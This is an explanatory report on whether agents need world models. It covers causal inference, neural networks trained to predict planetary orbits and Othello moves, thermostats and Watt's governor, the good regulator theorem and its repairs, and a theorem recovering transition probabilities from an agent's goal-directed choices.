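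*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives the simplest form of the problem. When X and Y vary together, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, and all three arrangements can produce identical observations. Setting X by hand changes Y only if X causes Y. No formula that uses only the observations can predict the effect of setting X in all three cases, because it would have to give different answers for the same input.

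Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, observations do not determine what interventions would do. More computing power or more data of the same kind does not help. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), even a tiny intervention can produce an arbitrarily large gap between what one observes and what would result from acting.

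Observations can be enough if the hospital also knows something about causes. Suppose it records blood pressure and knows that doctors' prescriptions depend only on blood pressure and chance. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the rest, about 2% survive with the drug and 31% without it. Averaging these rates in proportion to the size of each group gives the correct survival rates of 25% if everyone is treated and 40% if nobody is. The hospital can also work out that 47% would survive if doctors treated only the patients with high blood pressure, although no doctor has ever followed that policy strictly.

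Cartwright measures the effectiveness of a strategy with the same kind of average, and stresses that it works only if the groups are divided by the right factors. Her example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. In most departments, admission rates were about equal or favoured women, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Dividing applicants by department is a reasonable defence against the charge of discrimination because applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejection. Dividing them by roller-skating ability might also make the gap disappear, but nobody would accept that as a defence, so the numbers alone do not determine which division to use.

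A randomised trial would give the hospital the figures of 25% and 40% without any knowledge of blood pressure or resistance, because a coin toss would decide who took the drug. An agent can therefore learn what its actions do by trying them. But it would need further assumptions to apply the result to a different dose or to a population with fewer resistant patients.

So the third step is right about actions that change the thing the agent wants to predict, but some choices don't change it. To set its prices, TIAA needs to know how long its customers will live, and its prices do not affect how long they live. The correlation between holding a policy and living longer is enough for that decision, as long as the same sorts of people keep buying policies.

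### What counts as a law

The fourth step equates regularities that hold under intervention with the laws of the system, so how much the argument proves depends on what "law" means. In principle, the laws of quantum mechanics govern every molecule in a boiling egg, but a cook does not need them and could not do the calculations. The cook only needs to know that longer boiling makes the yolk firmer. This is a *coarse-grained law*, which describes a system using only a few large-scale quantities. The cook can use it to choose a boiling time because it still holds when the cook sets that time.

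A correlation might not hold when the cook acts on it. Kitchens with copper pans might serve better eggs because richer restaurants buy copper pans and also hire better cooks, in which case buying a copper pan will not help. A table of results for three, four and five minutes does hold when the cook acts on it, but the cook cannot use it to predict the result for six minutes without assuming that the trend continues.

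Coarse-grained laws hold only under a limited range of conditions. An egg that takes four minutes to boil at sea level will still be runny after four minutes on a high mountain. A cook who knows that heat sets the egg, and that water boils at a lower temperature in thin air, will know to leave it in longer. This deeper knowledge helps only because conditions differ from those at sea level. The philosopher James Woodward treats causal claims as claims about what happens under interventions, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that these claims depend on which kinds of intervention one allows.

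If any regularity that holds under the relevant interventions counts as a law, the argument works for untried actions that affect the outcome, but its conclusion is modest, for example that the cook has to know something about eggs. If "law" means a fundamental or universal principle, the fourth step is false.

An agent can choose well without a full account of the mechanism. Pearl's third level, *imagining*, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. In the drug example, only about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues show that knowing what every intervention does to a population is almost never enough to settle such questions. A hospital could therefore know enough to choose a policy without knowing how the drug affects each patient.

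An agent can predict some motions without knowing which law produces them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two possible forces pulling an object towards a centre. One weakens with distance r as 1/r², like gravity, and the other grows in proportion to r, like a spring's pull. Both have strength 1 at distance 1. An object that starts there, moving at speed 1 at right angles to the pull, follows the same circle with the same timing under either law. Even with an infinitely long and perfectly accurate recording of that motion, no one could tell which law is at work.

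Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the two laws, because the first force then has strength 1/4 and the second has strength 2. With moderately noisy measurements, an observer can identify the correct law about 75% of the time from one release and about 99.7% of the time from 16. Watching the circular orbit, however many times, doesn't help the observer tell which law is correct. An agent that only has to predict the circular orbit can use either law, but one that might stop or move the object needs to know which is correct.

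Learning a law across its whole domain can take a very large amount of experimentation. Yuan and Liu calculate how much an agent needs if it assumes little more than that similar states change in similar ways. In the worst case, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as much experimentation for a law with one variable, and over 16,000 times as much for a law with ten. The agent needs far less if it already knows that the law is one of two candidates, or if it needs the law only in the region where its options differ.

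### A network that predicted orbits

Two teams have used simulated planets to test whether neural networks discover the law behind the data they learn to predict. For comparison, in the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the real planets as ellipses, which predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between each planet and the sun, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. With Newton's law, astronomers could also answer questions that Kepler's ellipses did not cover.

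In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, which Kepler described, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions capture, and 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

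To find out what else the network had learned, the team devised an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner needs one, wherever it comes from. If training on orbits had given the network a Newtonian bias, it should generalise from a few new examples in a Newtonian way. The probe has four steps:

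1. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They make up many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. They train a separate copy of the network a little further on each data set.
4. They compare the copies' answers on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same answer from each copy, while inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

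For orbits, the team used 100 data sets of 100 examples each and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that was given the true state. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team then trained the network further to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a short formula that fitted the network's predicted forces. They ran the search on five samples, each representing a different galaxy, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. When the program searched the oracle's predictions, it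 found the correct law all five times.

This does not show that the network contained five laws of gravity, because the program had to return some formula, and different samples can produce different formulas if the predictions are mostly error. The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not work out the mass from the planet's path, whereas the oracle received it directly. To help the network, the team had given it the true force at two points in each test system.

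Missing masses don't seem to fully explain the failure. In the test on our own solar system, the team had rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass no longer mattered, and the network still predicted them poorly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably, and the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong. Three language models from 2025 mostly did poorly on a small version of the force test too, though nobody had told them that the numbers were forces. Their results are little guide to what current models can do.

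The network may not have needed to learn about forces to predict the orbits. The team generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation and left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet followed a fixed ellipse. A network that extended ellipses perfectly would make no errors in training, so training would not push it towards Newton's law.

Results from the board game Othello support this explanation. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time, but it did not reliably generalise according to where the pieces were. Its training task required it to distinguish positions by their legal next moves, and it tended to treat different positions alike if those moves were the same. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

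The networks could still use what they had learned to answer new questions. The team trained the Othello transformer further to judge which player had more pieces on the board, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network with no earlier training on games. Across five types of network, those that scored better on the probe tended to do better on new questions about the board, though five is a small sample. The issue matters outside games because people already use predictive AI to estimate the properties of chemical compounds that nobody has made, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* notes.

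### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found three causes of the failure. The first was the way the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own set of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike, at first, than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the trained network's numbers, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of blurred clouds. A network needs accurate positions to work out distances, which it needs in order to work out gravity.

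Using fewer bins helps, but makes positions less precise. In a simpler system that moved back and forth along a line, the error in the learned map grew with the number of bins V and shrank with the amount of data D, roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15. Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors, which sent the simulated planet into the sun or into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tested.

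The network now predicted well and had accurate positions, but it still did not favour Newton's approach. The remaining factor was how many past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's current position and velocity determine what it does next, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. The team trained networks that could see between 2 and 100 past positions, then tested how accurately they could read various quantities off each network's internal activity:

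| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the gravitational force almost perfectly. With 100, it represented the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. As the number of positions increased from two to 100, the networks gradually shifted from representing the force to representing the ellipse. The training data came from the same law in every case, so the data alone did not determine which description the network learned.

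On familiar orbits, the networks didn't need to represent the force to predict well, and those that fitted ellipses instead made more accurate predictions. A curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two, so its errors grow more slowly over a long forecast.

Liu and colleagues did not repeat the tests that the earlier network had failed. Their simulations had a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which is much easier to learn than a law that also involves varying masses. They also looked only for quantities they already knew about. Reading the force off a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it to make predictions, or that it could answer new questions about forces. They argue that a network that represents the mechanism should perform better in situations unlike its training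 data, but describe this as speculation.

A direct test would be to let an agent give the planet a sudden push that sends it into a new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would probably predict badly until the positions from before the push had dropped out of its input, because they lie on a different ellipse. A network that calculates the force could predict the new orbit from two positions recorded after the push, because the same force law applies to both orbits. Neither team included such a push in its experiments.

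## Controllers with no visible model, and the good regulator theorem

Unlike the planet networks, which made predictions without acting on anything, many devices and animals act and get the right result but show no sign of predicting it. If they really have no world model, an agent can get good outcomes without one. Yet in 1970 two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, published a theorem whose title rules this out.

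### Responding to what is happening now

A simple thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. It has no information about the weather, the insulation or the power of the heater, and it would work just as well without adjustment if the heater were twice as powerful. It does rely on the heater warming the room when switched on and being able to replace the heat lost through the walls. If the thermostat were wired to an air conditioner instead, it would start cooling when the room got cold and carry on as the room got colder.

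James Watt's centrifugal governor kept a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed as its load changed. The engine's flywheel turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve opened (Bechtel 1998, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*).

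At a steady speed, the angle φ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos φ = g/(lΩ²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at a speed of 5 and 57° at a speed of 6. The governor never estimates the load. It waits for the load to change the engine's speed, and then the change in speed moves the valve.

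In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. More light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. An onlooker might call the first cart timid and the second aggressive. The second cart finds lamps because the sensor nearer a lamp normally receives more light, but it would also drive into a mirror that reflected a lamp's light towards it.

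A fielder can catch a high ball in a similar way, by running so that the ball stays at a constant angle above the horizon. Suppose the ball is falling towards a point in front of the fielder or behind, h metres above eye level and d metres away horizontally. The angle α at which the fielder sees it satisfies tan α = h/d, so

d = h / tan α.

If α stays at 45°, the ball is 20 metres away horizontally when it is 20 metres up, and 5 metres away when it is 5 metres up. As h shrinks to zero, so does d, and the ball arrives where the fielder is. The fielder does not need to estimate the ball's speed or spin, or the wind. But the rule works only if the fielder can see the ball all the way down and run fast enough. The fielder also can't use it to predict where the ball will land, so knowing in advance whether the ball will clear the fence requires another method.

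### Does the governor represent anything?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor as a model for how minds might work. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, measures the steam pressure, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor has no such steps. Van Gelder argued that it does not even represent the engine's speed, partly because its arms lag behind whenever the speed changes.

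Bechtel disagrees. On his account, one thing represents another if it carries information about it for something that uses that information. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle that could. The lag means only that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, as anything that can represent can also do. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) also rejects the argument from the lag, and concludes that the governor computes. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist describing the governor this way because its arms physically push the valve shut as well as carrying information to it.

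Bechtel has the stronger argument, but representing the engine's present speed is different from predicting its future speed. Nothing in the governor corresponds to the speed the engine would reach if the valve opened further. The arms might count as a very crude world model in Li and colleagues' sense, which requires only a representation of the current state, but they do not approximate a transition function.

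### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on similar principles. In 1991 he argued that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of maintaining an internal map, because "the world is its own best model". A map takes time to build and goes out of date, while the world is always current and complete.

He based part of his case on the record of robots that did use maps. Shakey, built around 1970, turned camera images into a logical description of its surroundings and planned its actions from that. It worked because its builders had prepared the rooms. The walls were plain and evenly lit, with dark skirting boards, and the rooms held little except large blocks and wedges with faces painted different colours. In the 1980s, teams working on a self-driving vehicle for the US military first tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path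 along it. The models were often absurdly wrong. Two teams succeeded without a three-dimensional model, by finding the road in the camera image and steering to stay on it.

Brooks also pointed out that neurons manage at most about a thousand steps a second, so there is time for only a few steps in a row between seeing something and reacting to it. A robot can save work by tracking things according to how they affect it. For example, a program that played a video game kept track of "the bee that is chasing me now" without needing to know whether it was the same bee as two minutes earlier. Brooks's robots could store information, but they had no central description of the world.

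He believed that this approach could eventually account for all of human intelligence, and said that the question was empirical. The approach is limited because sensors detect only how things are now, so they reveal the result of an action only after the agent has taken it. That is good enough for a fielder, who can correct a bad step with the next one. A courier can look at an icy bridge, but can sense whether it will hold a heavy van only by driving onto it. Bechtel cites other philosophers who argue that long-range planning needs internal representations because the things being planned for are not there to be sensed.

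### Who did the predicting?

A defender of prediction can reply that the thermostat's designer did the predicting beforehand. The designer knew that heaters warm rooms and used this world model once, to decide how to wire the switch. The thermostat then needs only a policy. This reply is fair for thermostats, and it explains why they fail when the designer's assumptions are wrong.

This argument is less convincing when nobody designed the policy. Suppose someone who knows nothing about light or motors wires one of Braitenberg's carts both ways, tries each version near a lamp and keeps the one that reaches it. They end up with the right wiring without having predicted which it would be. Evolution works similarly on a vast scale, eliminating animals whose responses fail, and a fielder may learn the constant-angle rule through practice without being able to state it. Model-free learning is based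 on the same process of learning which actions lead to reward without predicting the next state.

A successful policy depends on information about what actions lead to, and that information can come from trials instead of forecasts. One could still say that evolution "predicted" that the responses would work, but then "prediction" would mean only having come to fit one's surroundings, and the claim that success requires prediction would be almost empty. Like records of past cases, policies that come from trials are reliable only while the conditions that mattered in the trials continue to hold.

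### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a stronger claim. They argued that a successful regulator must contain a model whether someone built it deliberately or it "simply developed" as the regulator improved. Their set-up has four variables:

- D, the disturbance, which tends to push things off course;
- S, the state of the system that the disturbance affects;
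- R, the regulator's response;
- Z, the outcome, which S and R jointly determine.

In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, D includes the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its *entropy*:

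H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over all possible outcomes z.

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. Conant and Ashby focus on regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance instead of waiting for an error. A cow's brain generates more heat if its blood cools, but normally the skin detects cold air first, so the cow starts warming itself before its blood cools. A regulator that waits for an error, as a thermostat does, can never remove all variation, because the error has to occur before it can respond.

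Suppose a building's controller can see whether the weather is cold, mild or hot, each of which is equally likely. It can heat the building, do nothing or cool it, with these results:

| Response | Cold weather | Mild weather | Hot weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | comfortable | too hot | too hot |
| Do nothing | too cold | comfortable | too hot |
| Cool | too cold | too cold | comfortable |

The proof shows that an optimal regulator has no use for randomness:

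1. Suppose the controller heats in cold weather and cools in hot weather, but tosses a coin in mild weather to decide between doing nothing and cooling. The building is comfortable with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits.
2. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. If the controller does nothing on three quarters of mild days, the entropy falls to about 0.41, and if it does nothing on all of them, the entropy falls to zero.
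3. The same applies to any regulator that gives two responses in the same state with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more likely overall would lower the entropy, so that regulator was not optimal. (If the two outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction works.)
4. An optimal regulator may therefore choose at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome, such as two equally good heaters. Always using the same heater changes nothing about the outcome and makes the regulator simpler.

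The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one definite response in each state, which is all the theorem proves. That is, R = h(S) for some function h. Here h assigns heating to cold weather, doing nothing to mild weather and cooling to hot weather.

### Why the theorem falls short of its title

The function h is what this report calls a policy, as *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* also observes. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But a world model of the building would contain all nine entries in the table, while h only picks out one response in each column and does not record what any of the nine combinations would lead to.

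The function h also doesn't have to depend on the state. Suppose the building gets a new cooling system so powerful that it makes every room too cold in any weather. A controller that always runs it produces the same outcome every day, so the entropy is zero and the controller is an optimal regulator. A constant response is still a function of the state, so by the theorem's standard the controller is a model of the weather, even though it ignores the weather.

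Part of the problem is that entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not how good. Choosing a better goal would rule out the freezing building but not constant responses. In a deep cellar that stays at the right temperature for wine all year, the best policy is always to do nothing, and that policy would still count as a model of the weather above.

The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model in their sense, for example if it alternates at random between two equally good heaters, but they dismiss such regulators as unnecessarily complex. They also find no natural point at which things stop being models. Their examples include a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map on which only the connections are accurate. They remark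 that one might seem able to make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. They still conclude that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it counts even a constant response as a model.

### A memory for decisions not yet known

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the state, so it never has to work anything out. His first repair gives it only an observation, from which it must infer the state, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two observations imply the same probabilities for each state, they present the same decision problem, and the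 simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. It therefore behaves as if it first calculated the probabilities and then chose a response. It might do neither internally, since a lookup table from observations to responses would behave identically.

His second repair forces something to exist inside the regulator. Suppose a trader reads a weather forecast in the morning, can keep only a short note of it, and learns in the evening what decision to make. There are three possible forecasts:

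| Forecast | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B, from another station and worded differently | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 10% |

If the decision in the evening is always to name the most likely weather, the answer is "cold" after every forecast, and the note can be blank. If the decision might instead be whether to pay £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if the weather is cold, the note has to contain more. The ticket is worth £7 on average after forecasts A and B but only £5 after C, so the note has to distinguish C from the other two, but not A from B. If the ticket could have any price and be for any kind of weather, the note would have to distinguish any two forecasts that gave different probabilities.

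Wentworth proves the general result under four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions. It receives some information early and has to store what it needs from it until the rest arrives. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions. And the later information can present enough different decisions that any two different sets of probabilities for the possible states would lead to different choices in at least one of them. The regulator must then store all the probabilities of the possible states given the early information, and nothing else, though it can encode them in any way.

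This improves on the original theorem, because a constant response no longer qualifies, but its conditions are strict. An agent with plenty of memory could keep the whole forecast, and the proof does not cover agents that decide well but not perfectly. Also, the regulator must store an estimate of the state, not a transition function. The trader's note contains the probability of cold weather, but the fact that cold weather makes the ticket pay £10 is part of the rule for turning notes into decisions, and Wentworth's theorem does not require that rule to take any particular form. A later theorem by Richens and colleagues, about agents that can pursue many goals, concerns transition probabilities directly.

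### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a heater supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree that a room is below its target of 20 degrees, and the room loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree that it is warmer than the air outside. If it is 8 degrees outside, the temperature T settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

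20 − T = 0.2(T − 8), so T = 18.

A more sensitive heater that supplied 5 kilowatts per degree would bring the room to about 19.5 degrees. No heater of this kind can hold the room at 20, because it would then supply nothing and the room would cool. Watt's governor has the same flaw. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the valve stays wider only while the engine runs slower and the arms hang lower.

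The usual solution is to set the heater by a running total of past errors. The total rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, so it can stop changing only when the room is at 20 degrees. By then it is holding the heater at 2.4 kilowatts, the rate at which the room loses heat at that temperature. The total stays constant when the error is zero, just as the outside temperature stays constant, and in that sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance. If the outside temperature rose and fell in a regular daily cycle, the controller would need a component that oscillated with the same period to cancel the effect completely.

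The principle holds that, under certain conditions, the controller and the system it drives must together contain something that generates the kind of signal they have to follow or cancel. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* gives a short proof for linear systems but questions how much the proof reveals, since it mainly shows that two notions of containing a model are equivalent. This requirement is certainly limited. The running total reaches 2.4 kilowatts whether the heat is escaping through thin walls on a mild day or thick walls on a freezing one. It matches how the disturbance behaves over time without representing its cause.

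### Beliefs an observer can assign

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. The theorem covers agents that sense only part of their surroundings. It also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal maintaining its body temperature, and the beliefs an observer attributes to them are still about the environment.

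A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree per minute when it is off. After each change, the sensor reports only whether the temperature is 19 or below, 21 or above, or in between. The thermostat switches on at the first reading, switches off at the second and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts with the heater on at 19 degrees, it goes through four combinations over and over:

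on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19.

Virgo and colleagues call a set of combinations like this a *regulating set*. It contains at least one combination, every combination in it is acceptable, and the system never leaves it once inside. They count an agent as a good regulator if such a set exists.

The observer now assigns a belief to each state of the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with it. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when the heater is off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 with the heater on would expect 20 or 21 a minute later, and would conclude that it was 21 if the sensor then reported "21 or above". The thermostat switches the heater off at this point, and its new belief, 20 or 21, is vaguer but still correct.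 The definition allows an agent to forget, as long as it never rules out a temperature that the evidence leaves open.

The general proof is short because a system stays inside the regulating set exactly when the beliefs read off from that set update consistently. If the set contains only acceptable combinations, the agent always "believes" that its goal is being met. The theorem therefore needs few assumptions beyond its definition of regulation, but it applies only to systems that change in discrete steps without randomness.

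For the same reason, it applies to things that nobody would normally describe as having beliefs. A doorstop succeeds at keeping a door open, so an observer can assign it the belief that the door is in a position where it stays open. The doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast them with the model held by a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

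The observer also has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use if there are several. A different observer could assign the same thermostat different beliefs. These choices are not arbitrary, because they have to fit the thermostat's behaviour, but the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the device.

### Is the observer's model in the system?

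In the thermostat example, the observer supplied the transition function, including the fact that the heater warms the room by one degree per minute. Every belief update depended on this fact, but the thermostat doesn't store it. Its only internal variable is whether the heater is on or off, which carries some information about the present temperature.

In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) reached a similar conclusion about Watt's governor. They described the governor mathematically as a device that uses a model of a steam engine to minimise prediction errors. They argue that this model is only implicit, a description that serves an observer. They add that almost any system can be described this way, so the description may do little to explain how minds work, though it can still be a useful mathematical tool.

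*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes *having* a model from *being* one. On this view, the governor is a model of its environment for an outside observer, whereas some brains may have models and use them to make inferences. The distinction is a matter of degree. Claiming that a system has a model is justified if the claim leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it.

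The taxi network passes a test of this kind, since more of its rides reached their destination when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened its internal signal for the current intersection. A similar experiment on the governor would show that it uses its arms as a measure of speed, because holding them up by hand would close the valve and slow the engine. But the governor doesn't forecast what a wider valve would do, so it has no part that an experimenter could alter to change such a forecast.

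If a world model is something that can predict what an action would lead to, the governor and the thermostat do not have one, although their designers may. The two devices succeed because each serves a single goal in surroundings that suit its fixed response. An agent that has to meet new goals on request cannot rely on one fixed response in each state, because the right action changes with the goal.

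## Recovering a world model from a competent agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved that, unlike a thermostat, an agent needs a world model if it has to achieve many different goals that take several steps. One can calculate the environment's transition function, to within a known error, from the first action such an agent would choose for each goal on a suitable list. The proof covers agents of any design, including those trained by model-free learning.

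### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, so nothing that happens can be irreversible. If the courier's van falls through the ice, there must be some way to get it back on the road.

A goal consists of states to reach or actions to take, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can follow one another in a fixed order, and an agent may have a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repair steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

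The agent can be imperfect, but its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far its chance of success can fall below the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this one must achieve it at least 40% of the time. This limit must hold for every goal up to depth n. The agent must also be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are consistent.

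### Finding a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot stands at a line and throws a ball at a basket. The ball goes in with probability P = 0.3, and an observer who does not know this wants to find it out. The observer gives the robot the following goal:

*Either press the red button, then throw ten times and score at most r times; or press the blue button, then throw ten times and score more than r times.*

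The robot has to fetch the ball after each throw, but it can take as long as it likes, so it can always complete the ten throws. It cannot change its chance of scoring, because only this particular kind of throw counts. The only decision that matters is which button to press. The number of scores follows the binomial distribution, which gives these chances of success:

| r | Red button (at most r) | Blue button (more than r) | Better choice |
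|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | blue |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | blue |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | blue |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | red |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | red |

An optimal robot switches from blue to red at r = 3, the median number of scores, so the observer estimates P as 3/10. Any value of P between about 0.26 and 0.355 would produce a switch at the same point, so ten throws narrow P to that range, and more throws would narrow it further. The observer can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole transition function. The robot never has to throw a ball, because the observer only needs to know which button it would press.

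An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.2, it must succeed at least 80% as often as the best robot. Pressing red at r = 2 would succeed 38.3% of the time, which is less than 80% of the best robot's 61.7%, so this robot still has to switch at 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch only at 2, 3 or 4.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

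|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the depth of the goals. Each throw adds two sub-goals, one for making the throw and one for its result, and pressing the button adds one more. Ten throws therefore make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

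An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 500 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 50. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this bound, roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.01, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 50 is guaranteed only to within 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon may not need to learn every unlikely transition. Yet an unlikely transition can change which action is best. If losing the van carried a penalty of 1,000 instead of 50, a 1% chance of losing it would be enough to make the road the better route.

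### Goals one step away

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not contain a model of the environment if it pursues only goals that it must achieve at the next step. If a robot prefers an overarm throw to an underarm one, an observer learns that the overarm throw scores at least as often, but not how often either throw scores. However many such comparisons the observer collects, they are all consistent with every action having the same effect, and that effect could have any probability.

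Immediate choices can still depend on exact probabilities. The courier's decision about the bridge takes a single step, but it depends on whether the bridge holds with a probability above 0.933. The courier can compare the bridge with the road because the road has a known value. The goals in the theorem have no values and only succeed or fail, so repeated throws have to provide the comparison. The variety of comparisons an agent can make therefore seems to be what reveals a probability, and a long horizon is one way to create that variety.

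### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

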